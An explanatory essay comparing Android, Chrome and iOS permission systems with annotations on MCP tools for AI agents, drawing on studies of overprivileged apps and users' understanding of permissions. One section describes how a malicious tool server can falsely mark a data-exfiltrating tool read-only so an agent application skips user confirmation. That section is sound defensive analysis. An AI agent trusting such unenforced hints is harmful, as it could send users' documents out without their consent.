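# App permissions and browser extension manifests as precedents for agent tool annotations

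## What software declares about itself, and who checks it

In a software permission system, a program's developer declares in advance what the program needs, and the platform that runs it, such as a phone's operating system or a web browser, decides what it gets. Android has worked this way since the first Android phones in 2008, and iOS and the major browsers have their own systems. AI agents call small programs known as tools, and since 2025 tool developers have been able to attach similar-looking statements that briefly describe how each tool behaves.

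A declaration is a developer's statement, shipped with the software, of what the software needs or does. Enforcement is a check outside the software's control that stops it from doing what it was not granted. Either can exist without the other. A firewall blocks traffic whether or not the program's developer declared it, and a developer can declare anything on a platform that checks nothing.

A program that backs up a user's documents to its maker's server reads files and sends some of them over the network. So does a program that steals them. The two differ in which files they send, where the files go and whether the user wanted them sent, and a platform can see very little of that from the operations themselves. The backup program's developer would describe it differently depending on whether it was an Android app, a browser extension or a tool for an AI agent.

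### As an Android app

On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with its user's rights and can open whatever the user can open. Android instead gives each app its own user ID and its own process, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart. This kind of isolated environment, which confines a program to the resources it has been given, is called a sandbox. By default, an app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone.

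A permission is a named right to reach past that boundary, for instance to the contacts or the camera. Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, defines it as a string that the developer declares in the app's manifest and that the Android framework enforces at runtime. The manifest is a file inside the app's package, `AndroidManifest.xml`, which holds its declarations. One line there states that the backup app wants to read the phone's shared storage. Android gives every permission a line of its own, so the network takes another:

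```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE"/>
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET"/>
```

Android 13 and later divide the storage right by type of media, but the form of the declaration is unchanged.

The developer writes these lines. App stores and users read them in whatever wording the store or phone presents, and the operating system acts on them. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* separates install-time permissions, which the system grants automatically at installation, from runtime permissions, which the user is prompted to grant while the app is running. Reading storage requires a runtime permission on Android 6.0 and later, while network access is an install-time permission. The phone therefore asks the user of the backup app whether it may read storage, but not whether it may use the network.

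If the developer of a backup app leaves the storage permission out of its Android manifest, the app can't read the files, and the omission hurts only the app. There is a known leak in this system. An app that holds a permission can expose a component to other apps, and if its developer forgets to require the same permission of those apps, they can use it indirectly. A developer who requests too much faces fewer consequences. The manifest can request the camera even if the backup app never uses it, and the permission system itself doesn't check whether the request was necessary. The permission lines also don't state what the access is for, so an honest backup service and one that steals files can have identical manifests. An Android manifest is therefore reliable as an upper limit on access, but much less reliable as an account of what the app does.

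Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, software should hold only the rights its task needs. Android's guidance for developers is to request only the permissions that the user's chosen action requires, and to look first for a way to do it without any. A backup app that copies one folder should therefore have access only to that folder. Android's storage permission can't be limited to a single folder, but a user can grant access to one through the system file picker, and the app then needs no storage permission.

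### As a browser extension

An extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser. Its manifest is a file called `manifest.json`, and its right to read or change pages on named websites is a host permission. Chrome treats a document on the user's disk as a page whose address begins with `file://`, so a backup extension could cover both halves of its work in one line:

```json
"host_permissions": ["file:///*", "*://backup.example/*"]
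```

Here too, the developer writes the declaration and the browser reads it. According to Chrome for Developers' *Declare permissions*, Chrome turns some permissions into warnings that the user sees before installation, and it shows a new warning if the developer later adds or changes addresses in this line of the manifest. Even with the line in place, the extension cannot run on files on disk (`file://` addresses) until the user turns on that access on the extension's details page.

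If the developer leaves out a needed permission, the extension lacks that ability, much as on Android, because permissions determine which capabilities the browser exposes. The second address in the line restricts less than it appears to. It lets the extension read the backup server's replies and act on that site's pages, but the developer can set up their own server to accept data under the ordinary rules of the web, without any host permission. So the browser restricts reading files quite tightly and sending data rather loosely, roughly as Android does.

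Short permission lists help protect users from dishonest developers, and they also limit what an attacker can do after taking over an extension. According to Chrome for Developers' *Declare permissions and warn users*, the attacker gains every permission the extension held, including those it never used.

### As a tool for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software as well as produce text. Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for the user to carry out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a function that the model can request, such as querying a database, sending an email or uploading a folder. A tool server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. The agent application is the program the user opens, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It runs the agent,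 connects it to tool servers and shows approval prompts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024, sets the format of the messages between application and server. MCP calls the application the host, and the component inside it that talks to a single server a client. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the protocol's main software kits.

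Suppose the backup program is now a tool named `back_up_folder`. The application begins by sending the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns, for each tool, a name, a description, a schema of the arguments it takes and, if the author supplied them, annotations. The application merges the answers from all its servers into one catalogue and puts it before the model. When the user types a request to back up some tax papers, the model picks a tool from the catalogue and writes out the arguments. It cannot run anything itself. The application intercepts the choice, and this is the natural moment to involve a person. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that applications show users the inputs before sending them. In the language of such specifications that is a "should", which an application may have reasons to disregard,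 and not a "must". If nobody refuses, the client sends a message whose core is this:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "back_up_folder",
              "arguments": { "path": "Documents/Taxes" } } }
```

The full message also includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, because the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and made every request self-contained. The server runs its code and returns a result. The application passes the result to the model, which may answer the user or choose another tool.

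The application can observe the message it sends and the result it gets back. In between, the server opens files and makes connections with whatever rights its environment allows, and a server on the user's own machine often runs as an ordinary process with the user's rights. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent, and it keeps each server from reading the whole conversation or looking into other servers. It also requires servers to "respect security constraints", but this is an obligation on their developers and doesn't restrict what a server can do. The application can decline to make a call, but the protocol gives it no way to limit what the server does once the call arrives.

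The tool's author can describe the tool in a line of annotations, optional metadata about its behaviour. For the backup tool an honest line would be:

```json
"annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "openWorldHint": true }
```

The server's developer writes the backup tool's annotation, and the agent application reads it. The annotation means that the tool changes something and may interact with parties outside a closed domain. It doesn't mention files, private data or sending, because none of the protocol's four behavioural hints covers them. Unlike a permission, which names a resource, a hint describes an action. There is no field for what a user of the backup tool would most like to know, which is that documents leave the machine. An honest developer also gains little by writing the annotation, since applications following the protocol assume the same two values when it is missing.

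A dishonest author gains more from a false annotation. If the line reads `"readOnlyHint": true`, an application that trusts the server may skip its confirmation dialog, and the tool can send the documents out without the user being asked. No part of the protocol compares the hint with what the server does. According to the Model Context Protocol project's own blog, a server can claim to be read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft should use network controls or sandboxing. The specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it leaves each application to decide which servers to trust. A server's name offers little help because, according to the protocol's schema, it is self-reported and the protocol does not verify it. Android can at least check an app's signing certificate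 before it grants certain permissions.

Developers can also mislabel a tool in good faith. The schema defines a read-only tool as one that does not modify its environment. A developer who takes "environment" to mean the user's disk could mark the backup tool read-only, since every file there stays as it was. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for the protocol's C# software kit, has a stricter definition, under which a read-only tool creates, updates or deletes no data "in any system". By that definition the backup tool is not read-only, because its upload creates a copy in another system.

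A manifest line is part of the mechanism that grants access, whereas an annotation only describes the tool. If the storage line is deleted from the Android manifest, the app can no longer read the files, but a tool works exactly as before if its annotations are deleted or falsified. Annotations are also easier to change. Chrome warns the user when an extension's list of sites changes, whereas an MCP server may change its list of tools at any time, and the specification only recommends that servers that support change notices send one to the application.

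### Three questions

The history of phones and browsers supplies evidence on three questions that the backup program raises.

Android enforces an app's declaration about what data it can read, but barely controls where the app sends that data. The protocol itself does not enforce tool annotations. Whoever runs a tool server can add enforcement, though, by confining the server to a sandbox or by placing a gateway that rejects some calls between the application and the server. A declaration backed by such a check starts to work like a line in a manifest.

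An overbroad request is a request for more permissions than the software uses. Enforcement doesn't prevent this, because the platform enforces the requested limit even when it is far too wide. Overbroad requests can also be unintentional, since a developer who builds a library into an app takes on the permissions that the library requires. Tool annotations are hints that request no permissions, so they cannot request too many. The excess would instead lie in a server that offers tools the task does not need, or that holds a password to an entire account when access to one folder would be enough.

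*Do users understand what they approve?* CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions*, a guide for Android programmers, describes a permission as a way to require developers to notify users about something that might worry them. On that view, a permission has failed if the person who taps "allow" doesn't understand the notice, even if the check behind it works perfectly. The user of the backup app sees a question about storage, while the user of the backup tool may see a tool's name and a folder path, or no question at all if the application has relied on the tool's hint.

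## Permissions declared at installation, 2008 to 2012

Google opened its app store in 2008 under the name Android Market. In the store's first years, Google didn't review or restrict the apps that developers published there. Instead, it relied on a list that the phone showed the user before each installation, naming the protected resources the app could reach. The user had to accept the whole list or go without the app. Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026), in *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, call this "all-or-none access".

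The speaker at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* described two purposes for a list of permissions declared at installation. It can alert a user to malware, as when a simple game requests permission to delete every file on the device. It also limits what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw in a legitimate app. Both purposes fail if dangerous permissions are common, because the malicious game then looks like any other app and almost every flawed app is worth attacking.

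### Android's list and its three levels

By 2011, installing an app from the Android Market took a user through two pages. The first had a description, reviews, screenshots and a "Download" button, and the second listed the app's permissions, with each general category in a large heading and the specific permission in a smaller label. Tapping a permission opened a dialog with details, sometimes including what a malicious app could do with it. The user could then accept all the permissions or cancel, but could not, for example, install a backup app and deny it network access. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, describes these pages and reports that only 17% of the people studied paid attention to permissions during an installation. Unofficial stores such as Amazon's could omit the list, but Android's own installer displayed it before installing any app.

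The developer wrote the list of permissions, but according to MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Android security*, an app could not change its manifest without a new installation and a new request to the user.

Google, for its part, decided how hard each permission was to get. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, give the number of permissions in Android 2.2 as 134 and describe the three levels into which Google sorted them:

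- Normal permissions cover actions that could annoy users but not harm them, such as changing the wallpaper.
- Dangerous permissions cover actions that could spend the user's money or expose private information, such as sending text messages or reading the contacts.
- Signature and system permissions cover the most powerful actions, such as deleting other apps or controlling the phone's backup process. An app could get one only if it carried the device manufacturer's signature or, for some of them, if it sat in a special system folder.

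In practice, only preinstalled apps could hold permissions of the last kind. Android ignored other apps' requests for them, so users never had to judge those requests. The user's judgement mattered most at the dangerous level, where an unknown developer's app could gain real power just by requesting it.

Apps could also define their own permissions to protect the parts they exposed to other apps, and an attacker could subvert the levels of these permissions. According to the MIT notes, if two apps defined a permission with the same name, the phone kept the first definition. A malicious app installed first could define an important permission as normal, and Android would ignore a later app's attempt to make it dangerous. Any app could then get the permission without the user being asked.

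Android divided permissions finely. Permission to change the contacts did not include permission to read them, and permission to switch Wi-Fi on or off did not include permission to see its state. Felt and colleagues had expected a stronger permission to cover a weaker one on the same resource. They found one exception: an app with access to precise location could also use nearly every function that accepted approximate location. Fine division keeps each permission small, which suits least privilege, but it lengthens the list that users have to read.

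### Where Android made the check

An app reaches the phone's functions through Android's API, the set of functions that programs may call. Part of the API is a library, and each app's process has a copy that runs with the app's rights. The rest runs in the system process, which does not have the same restrictions. Felt and colleagues trace a call that reads text from the clipboard. The app calls the library's public function, `ClipboardManager.getText()`, which calls a stub, a private part of the library. The stub turns the call into a request and sends it to the system process, where a service called `ClipboardService` performs the operation.

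If the operation requires a permission, the service calls a validation mechanism in the system process before performing it, to check whether the calling app holds that permission.

Google also put some checks in the library, but developers can bypass them. Java, the language of most Android apps, has a feature called reflection that lets a program find and call classes and methods meant to be private. A developer can use it to call the stub directly, skipping the check in the public function, and the request still reaches the system process. Reflection cannot reach the code in the system process, because that code runs in a separate virtual machine, so an app cannot bypass a check there without breaking into the system itself.

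For a few permissions, Android used the kernel instead. When a user installed an app with permission to use the internet, the phone's external storage or Bluetooth, Android added the app's user ID to a Linux group, and the kernel let only members of that group open the relevant files or network connections. The app could then open them itself, without going through a system service. The kernel's check also applied to native code, meaning code compiled for the processor and not written in Java. Native code could call the system API only through Java code, so those calls still went through the checks in the system process.

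The system process had no central list matching functions to permissions, so Google's programmers had to add a call to the validation mechanism in each function that needed protection. To find these calls, Felt and colleagues modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran automated tests that covered 85% of the API. They found 1,259 functions with a check.

Messages between apps, which Android calls intents, worked differently. A single component, the reference monitor, routed all of them and had the manifest of every installed app. If the receiving part of an app carried a permission label, the monitor delivered only messages from apps that held that permission. According to the MIT notes, the reason for this design is that programmers tend to forget security checks, and a monitor that reads manifests applies them by default. The design also lets a store analyse what an app may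 do without understanding its code. However, it controls access only to a whole service. A developer who wants different rules for different functions of that service still has to write checks into the app's code, and those checks don't appear in the manifest.

The permission list and the checks did not always match. Fifteen of the 134 permissions protected nothing in the standard API. One of them was `BRICK`, whose name suggests the power to disable the phone for good and which writers often cited as an especially frightening permission, but the only code that used it could not run. (HTC and Samsung used another of the fifteen in code that they had added for 4G networks.)

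The opposite error, access that required no permission, mattered more. Felt and colleagues tested 62 of Android's content providers, the databases through which apps share data, and found that 18, all in the phone's media store, required no permission for any of the operations they tried. In their study of users, they had written a quiz question about the camera permission and discovered afterwards that any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission. An app on the Android of that period could therefore have copied a user's photographs to a server, whether to back them up or to steal them, with only the internet permission, and the installation page would not have mentioned photographs.

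### Chrome's first extension manifest

Browser extensions had no such list in 2008. Firefox ran its extensions with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any of the user's files and start other programs. A third of Firefox users had at least one extension installed. Most extension developers meant well but knew little about security, and a malicious website that exploited a bug in an extension could do anything the extension could.

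Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined how 25 popular Firefox extensions used these rights. They found that 22 (88%) needed less than the full set, and that 19 (76%) used unnecessarily powerful APIs, which made it difficult to reduce their privileges. For example, if an extension saves a setting through a function that can write any file, nobody can remove its access to files without breaking it. A permission list added to Firefox as it stood would probably have included far more access than extensions needed. Barth and colleagues designed a new extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome. A sample of 25 popular extensions is a weak guide to all the others, but it is better evidence for the narrower point Google needed, that useful extensions can often manage with less. In 2015, *Sentinel* (Onarlioglu, Buyukkayhan and colleagues)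 still described many of Firefox's older extensions as overprivileged.

Before Chrome's developers had finished their system, the Chromium Blog's *Careful! Extensions Can Bite!* (2009) warned early users that an extension could access and change everything that happened in the browser, and that the technology that counted the messages in a Gmail inbox could also read all of the user's mail.

In the finished system, the first version of the manifest put two kinds of permission in one list:

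```json
"permissions": ["bookmarks", "https://mail.google.com/"]
```

The first entry is an API permission that lets the extension read and change the user's bookmarks. The second is a host permission for Gmail's site. Chrome showed the permissions to the user at installation, much as Android did.

For Chrome extensions, Google relied less on users reading the permission list than it did on Android. In *Security in Depth* (2009), a Chromium Blog post, Adam Barth distinguished malicious extensions from "benign-but-buggy" ones and relied on the manifest mainly to limit harm from the buggy ones. He wrote that a malicious extension might record passwords and send them to a server, but that well-intentioned extensions do exactly the same thing. For protection against malicious extensions, he relied on Google's extension gallery, where he expected them to earn a poor reputation and Google could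 remove them. Installing an extension from outside the gallery was meant to feel much like running an ordinary program, with the same risk.

Barth's example of a buggy extension was Gmail Checker, whose manifest requested access to Gmail. An attacker who took it over could not reach the user's bank, because the manifest limited the extension to one site. The attacker could presumably still read the mail, the danger described in the July 2009 warning, because the manifest did not restrict what the extension did within Gmail.

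Chrome also required developers to divide each extension in two. Content scripts run inside web pages and can read and change them. The core extension, which Barth called the background page, holds the permissions and has no direct contact with web pages. The two run in separate processes and communicate by messages. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) lists only two privileges for a content script, which can access the page it runs on and send messages to its own core.

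If a hostile email exploits a bug in the content script of a Gmail extension, the attacker can act on the Gmail page but can't use the extension's bookmarks permission. To get that permission, the attacker must also send the extension's core a message that makes it misbehave. Even then, the attacker gets only the permissions listed in the manifest.

Content scripts also run in what Chrome's developers called isolated worlds, which makes the first step difficult. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that each program with access to a page can modify it and see the others' changes, but that the programs cannot exchange references to JavaScript objects. A page therefore cannot call a content script's functions or read its variables.

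Carlini and colleagues tested how well this worked by reviewing 100 extensions from the official directory, 50 of them the most popular and 50 chosen at random. They found vulnerabilities in 40, but only three extensions had one in a content script, so isolated worlds worked well. Twenty-seven had vulnerabilities in the core, mostly open to attackers on the user's network, who could alter data or code that the extension loaded over an unencrypted connection. In half of the cases in the core, the permission list significantly reduced the severity. The division into two parts was less effective. It would have protected 62% of the extensions if isolated worlds had failed, but developers had undone it in the other 38%, on purpose or by accident. Chrome could not stop developers from writing a core that did whatever the content script requested, even though it could make them split the extension.

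The one deliberate gap in the scheme was binary plugins, native programs that none of these mechanisms restrained. About 1.4% of extensions contained them, and Google required a manual review of those extensions before they could appear in its store.

### One sandbox for every iPhone app

Apple ran every App Store app in a sandbox with the same kernel-enforced rules. Developers did not declare what their apps would use, and users were not given a choice. *iPhone Privacy* (Seriot, 2010) reported that the sandbox kept apps away from each other's data and from places such as the music library, but that any app could read the whole address book without the user's knowledge, and could change or delete entries. Apps could also get the phone's own number, recent Safari searches, words from the keyboard's cache and the last GPS location. Seriot told eWEEK that the rules were loose enough for an app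 to read several preference files belonging to other apps.

He published the source code of a demonstration program and asked his readers to imagine spyware in the form of a breakout game that harvested data while the user played. On Android, a game that harvested contacts would have had to list the permission to read them, and a suspicious user could have declined to install it, but the iPhone had no such list.

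Apple relied on rules and on review by its own staff. *PiOS* (Egele, Kruegel and colleagues) reports that the developer licence forbade an app to transmit any data without the user's express consent, and that an app could request consent only for data which its function directly required. Apple reviewed each app against these terms and signed the ones it accepted, and unmodified iPhones ran only apps that Apple had signed. The rules covered why an app used data and where it sent the data, which an Android manifest did not. But a reviewer had to detect a breach before it harmed the phone's owner, and Apple did not publish how its reviewers worked. They checked for private functions that Apple had closed to developers, but the address book functions were officially available, so a spying app could use them without standing out.

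Several apps did get through, and Apple removed them only after they had sent users' data off their phones. In July 2008 it removed the game Aurora Feint, which uploaded all of the user's contacts to the developer's server, allegedly to find friends who also played. In September 2009 it removed MogoRoad, a Swiss traffic app, after users complained of sales calls from the company. Apple also removed games by the developer Storm8, which had more than 20 million downloads and collected users' phone numbers.

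Computerwoche's *Experts Not Surprised By iPhone Malicious App Report*, an article from the time, reported that Android told users what data an app would access but reviewed apps less strictly than Apple did, and that the iPhone relied solely on Apple's reviewers to keep malicious apps from users' data.

Egele and colleagues tried to measure how much the reviewers achieved. Their tool searched an app's compiled code for paths from a function that read sensitive data to one that sent data over the network. They ran it on 825 free apps from the App Store and 582 from Cydia, an unofficial source for phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions. All but a few apps in both groups left personal information such as the address book alone. Apple had never reviewed the Cydia apps, so it is hard to credit the review for the good behaviour. The method may have missed some leaks, however, because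 the tool assumed that an app had requested consent whenever it interacted with the user between reading the data and sending it.

More than half of the apps sent out the phone's unique device number without telling the user, and companies could use it to build a profile of the apps a person used. An Android app at least had to request a permission to get the same kind of number. But according to MIT CSAIL, that permission also covered access to the phone's state, which many apps needed for ordinary reasons, so a user who saw it on the list could not tell which of the two the app needed.

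## What studies of install-time permissions found, 2011 and 2012

The value of Android's permission list depended on what developers requested and how users judged those requests. Researchers had speculated about both but had few measurements until 2011 and 2012, when a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published several studies, most with Adrienne Porter Felt as lead author.

### Finding permissions that an app cannot use

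To decide whether an app requests too many permissions, a researcher has to know which ones it needs. Google's documentation for Android 2.2 listed the required permissions for only 78 of the 1,259 functions in which Felt and colleagues found a permission check. Six of the 78 entries did not match the phone's behavior. One of them named a permission that did not exist, and five of the apps the researchers later examined requested it.

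The researchers therefore built their own map from functions to permissions. They began with Randoop, a program that calls functions and uses the values they return as inputs to further calls. Randoop alone reached only 60% of the API, because many functions accept only particular objects or must be called in a particular order. For these functions, the researchers wrote a second test generator, which produced tests that a person could edit. They then repeated the calls that had triggered a permission check, with and without the permission. If a call failed without the permission and succeeded with it, the entry in the map was correct.

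Their tool, Stowaway, applied this map to finished apps. It disassembled an app's compiled code, listed the API functions the code called, and looked up the permissions they required. It also looked for uses of protected databases and messages. This gave the largest set of permissions the app could need, and Stowaway flagged any others in the manifest.

Stowaway relied on guesswork in some cases. For example, the kernel enforced the permission to write to the phone's SD card, so the logged checks did not show which functions needed it. Stowaway treated an app as needing this permission if its code or layout files contained the text "sdcard".

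Stowaway checked whether an app's code needed the permissions in its manifest, not whether those permissions fit what the user wanted the app for. It would not have flagged a game for requesting access to contacts if the game's code copied them to a server, because that code needs the permission. The study therefore measured careless requests much better than bad intentions.

In October 2010 the researchers downloaded 964 apps from the Android Market, most of them among the most popular free apps. They used 24 to develop Stowaway and checked 40 of the remaining 940 by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of the 40, and a review of the code confirmed 17. It then flagged 323 of the other 900 (35.8%).

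That figure includes 105 apps that used Java reflection in ways Stowaway could not follow, and the tool flagged more than half of them, some wrongly. Among the other 795 apps, the rate was 32.7%. The researchers reduced this to 30.4% to allow for false alarms, which made up 7% of the warnings in the hand-checked sample. About a third is a fair summary, though the true rate could be higher because Stowaway counted a permission as needed even if the code that used it could never run.

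Among the 795 apps, 56% of the overprivileged ones requested one unnecessary permission, and 94% of them requested four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to request the right permissions but making mistakes. I think this is the natural interpretation for most developers, since someone who didn't care would probably have requested many more.

### Why developers requested too much

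An Android app can ask another app to do a task. If a shopping app opens the phone's default camera app to take a picture, only the camera app needs the camera permission. Many developers seem to have missed this. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the default camera app this way. The same explanation fits 82% of the unnecessary requests for internet access, where the app sent the user to the browser, and 44% of the unnecessary requests for permission to make phone calls.

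Similar permission names also confused developers. Android had one permission to see the state of the network and another to see the state of Wi-Fi, and different functions required each one. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission unnecessarily, 71% did need the network permission. Other developers appear to have copied bad advice. In May 2011, the third-highest Google result for one system message wrongly claimed that an app needed a permission to receive it, and one of the hand-checked apps had made that mistake.

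Of the overprivileged apps, 8% still requested location permissions that Google had retired in 2008, and others had kept a permission for faking the phone's location, which developers normally use only in testing. Another 9% requested powerful permissions that Android would never have granted them.

Such mistakes tend to last, because an extra permission has no visible effect on the app and nothing prompts the developer to remove it.

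Developers also had a reason to request extra permissions on purpose. According to *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011), Android did not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions. A developer who might want the camera next year could request it now so that the later update would still be automatic. Stowaway could not distinguish such a plan from a mistake. The Stowaway paper proposed better documentation, which would help only with mistakes.

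### Later versions requested more

If confusion were the main cause, developers might be expected to correct their manifests as they gained experience. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years and counted 857 added permissions and 183 removed ones. Changes to Android itself explained only 19 of these 1,040 additions and removals. About two thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous-level permission.

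They also ran Stowaway on every version:

| Change over the period | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Never overprivileged | 43.6% |
| Overprivileged throughout | 25.2% |
| Became overprivileged | 19.6% |
| Stopped being overprivileged | 11.6% |

On these figures, the overprivileged share rose from about 37% to about 45%. I would treat that rise with some caution, because Stowaway's map described Android 2.2. One of the permissions that most often made a previously acceptable app overprivileged was for near-field communication, the short-range radio behind contactless payments, which Android introduced only in version 2.3. If Wei and colleagues used the original map, Stowaway would have flagged every app that requested this permission, including those that used it properly. The count of added and removed permissions doesn't have this problem, since it comes directly from the manifests.

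The manifests also contain signs of confusion. In half of the patterns that Wei and colleagues found in location requests, the app ended up with both the precise and approximate location permissions, although the precise one covers almost everything the approximate one does.

Confusion among outside developers can't explain all overprivilege, however. Wei and colleagues also examined 346 apps that HTC, Motorola, Samsung and LG had installed on their phones before sale, and found 66.1% of them overprivileged, even though manufacturers had every opportunity to learn how permissions worked on their own phones. Stowaway may have overstated this figure as well, because its map did not include the functions and permissions that manufacturers added. Users had the least control over these apps, since they never saw an installation page for them and usually couldn't remove them.

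### Who read the list

Felt and colleagues used both a survey and interviews, so that the weaknesses of one method would not also affect the other. In September 2011 they advertised the survey inside Android apps, offering a free music download, and got 308 valid responses. In October they interviewed 25 Android users from the San Francisco Bay Area, who used their own phones in a coffee shop. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. They asked each participant to find and install a shopping coupon app while thinking aloud, then asked what the permissions page had shown.

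| | Internet survey | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at permissions during one installation | 17.5% of 308, by their own account | 4 of 24 (17%), as the researchers observed |
| Understood permissions | 8 of 302 (3%) answered all three questions correctly | 6 of 25 (24%) explained at least 70% of an app's permissions correctly |
| Had cancelled an installation over permissions | 57% of 307, by their own account | 5 of 25 (20%), who could give details |

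Four people out of 24 is a small number, and the margin of error runs from 5% to 37%, but the figure is more credible because the two studies agree.

Ten of the 24 laboratory participants (42%) did not know that the page listed permissions. Two of them had assumed the text was legal terms and never read it. Another ten knew about the list but did not look at it that day, and three of these said, without being asked, that they used to look and had stopped. This is habituation, the tendency to approve repeated prompts without reading them. Android showed warnings for about 90% of apps, so a warning did little to distinguish one app from another. One participant said that the location permission had once worried her, but she gradually stopped caring because so many apps requested it.

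On a mailing list for web standards in February 2012, Boris Zbarsky called Android's security model "a joke", saying that everyone clicked through the permissions without reading them. Felt (2012) replied to the discussion and, in a later message, objected to the word "everyone". She wrote that about 18% of people looked at the permissions for a given installation and about 60% looked occasionally. She agreed that most people had no idea what the permissions meant, but considered that a separate problem of presentation.

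### What readers understood

Each survey respondent received three questions, drawn at random from a set of eleven. Each question showed a permission as it appeared on the installation page and asked what it allowed an app to do. Respondents could tick any of four choices, or answer "none of these" or "I don't know". An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no incorrect one.

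On average, respondents got 21% of their questions right. The strict scoring makes this result look somewhat worse than it was, since another 17% of answers were incomplete but contained nothing false, and 15% mixed correct and incorrect choices. Many people understood roughly what a permission was about but did not know its scope.

Android's page design caused some of these errors. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% chose the correct answer.

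The laboratory participants scored 39% on average, even though the researchers asked them about an app they already used. Fifteen of the 22 who explained internet access got it right, but none of the 20 who explained the permission to read the phone's state and identity did. Several of them thought it let the app listen to their calls.

The researchers then asked whether the same app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Only nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To answer "no", a user had to know that sending text messages required a separate permission and notice that it was missing from the list. Eleven people thought their app could send messages when it lacked the permission, including one with some Android programming experience. A permission list is therefore a poor guide to what an app cannot do unless the reader knows every permission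 that could have been on it.

### The camera question

The researchers ran into this problem themselves. One of the eleven questions showed the label "Take pictures" and offered these four choices:

- take pictures when you press the button
- take pictures at any time
- see other apps' pictures
- delete other apps' pictures

The researchers decided that all four choices were correct after learning that every app could access the photo library. The camera permission itself controls only the taking of new photographs and video, which would seem to make only the first two choices correct. Seven of the 72 people who were asked the question chose all four.

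I don't find the corrected key entirely satisfactory, because an app could delete photographs with or without the camera permission. Respondents who ticked only the first two choices described the permission accurately but got no credit. Others may have got full credit because they mistakenly assumed that a camera permission covers everything to do with pictures.

The choice of answer key makes little difference to the overall result. Twenty-seven people ticked each of the first two choices, and seven of them ticked all four, so at most 20 people ticked exactly the first two. Counting 20 more answers as correct would have raised the average score for the whole quiz from about 21% to about 22%.

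More seriously, even a user who understood every line of the installation page could not learn from it what every app could already do.

### Acting on the list

More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation because of permissions, compared with a fifth of the laboratory participants. The laboratory figure is more reliable. Survey respondents answered the question after the quiz, when permissions were on their minds, and saw the "yes" answers listed first. In the laboratory, the researchers asked for the details of each case.

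Cancelling an installation doesn't mean that the user understood the warning. Of the five participants who had cancelled an installation, two explained permissions very badly, and one of those two got none right. Only two of the 25 participants had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

Felt and colleagues thought a small group of experts might be enough to protect everyone else if they wrote reviews about suspicious requests. This is plausible, since six of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. But *Is this App Safe?* (Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan, 2012) studied apps on Facebook, Chrome and Android, and Wei and colleagues summarise its result as showing that ratings were not a reliable indicator of privacy risk. Popularity wasn't a reliable indicator either, since popular apps tended to request more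 permissions on all three platforms. Written reviews can explain problems that star ratings can't, but users would have to find and read them.

The researchers recommended showing fewer warnings and describing risks instead of resources. "Full Internet access", for instance, could become "use your data plan". They advised against letting users grant or refuse each permission separately until people understood permissions better. They also doubted that installation was the right time to ask, because users couldn't yet see what the app would use a permission for. Android's designers had chosen to ask then because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to approve everything. Later studies of runtime dialogs tested whether this happened.

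Their evidence comes from short encounters with the installation page and a quiz. In another study from the same period, Kelley and colleagues conducted 20 interviews on how Android users felt about and understood permissions, but did not measure attention or behaviour.

### What the lists achieved without readers

A permission list can limit the damage from a hijacked app even if nobody reads it. Felt concluded in her doctoral dissertation, *Towards Comprehensible and Effective Permission Systems*, that permissions were a valuable addition to a platform, although the warnings failed to inform most users.

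A dangerous permission is useful as a warning only if most apps have none. The permission list can still limit an attacker if most apps have a few, because an attacker who takes over one app gets only that app's permissions. Android's permissions failed badly as warnings but did better as limits. Chia and colleagues counted 65 dangerous permissions on Android and found that the average app requested only two or three, although some requested ten or more. The average Chrome extension requested about one of seven dangerous permissions.

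Felt, Greenwood and Wagner compared Android apps with Chrome extensions in 2011. According to Carlini and colleagues, this work found that permissions could reduce an extension's privileges without impairing its function, although some extensions requested more permissions than they needed. It also indicated that Android gained security by dividing access among many permissions. These findings did not establish how much the limits helped when an extension had a real flaw.

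Carlini and colleagues measured that on the 27 extensions in their review that had a vulnerable core. They rated each extension by the worst that an attacker could do with the permissions in its manifest:

- **High (12 extensions).** The attacker could read and change pages on every website.
- **Medium (8).** The attacker could reach private data such as the browsing history, or particular sites that hold important personal or financial information.
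- **Low (3).** The attacker could reach only sites without sensitive data, or could merely annoy the user.
- **None (4).** The extension had no permissions to steal.

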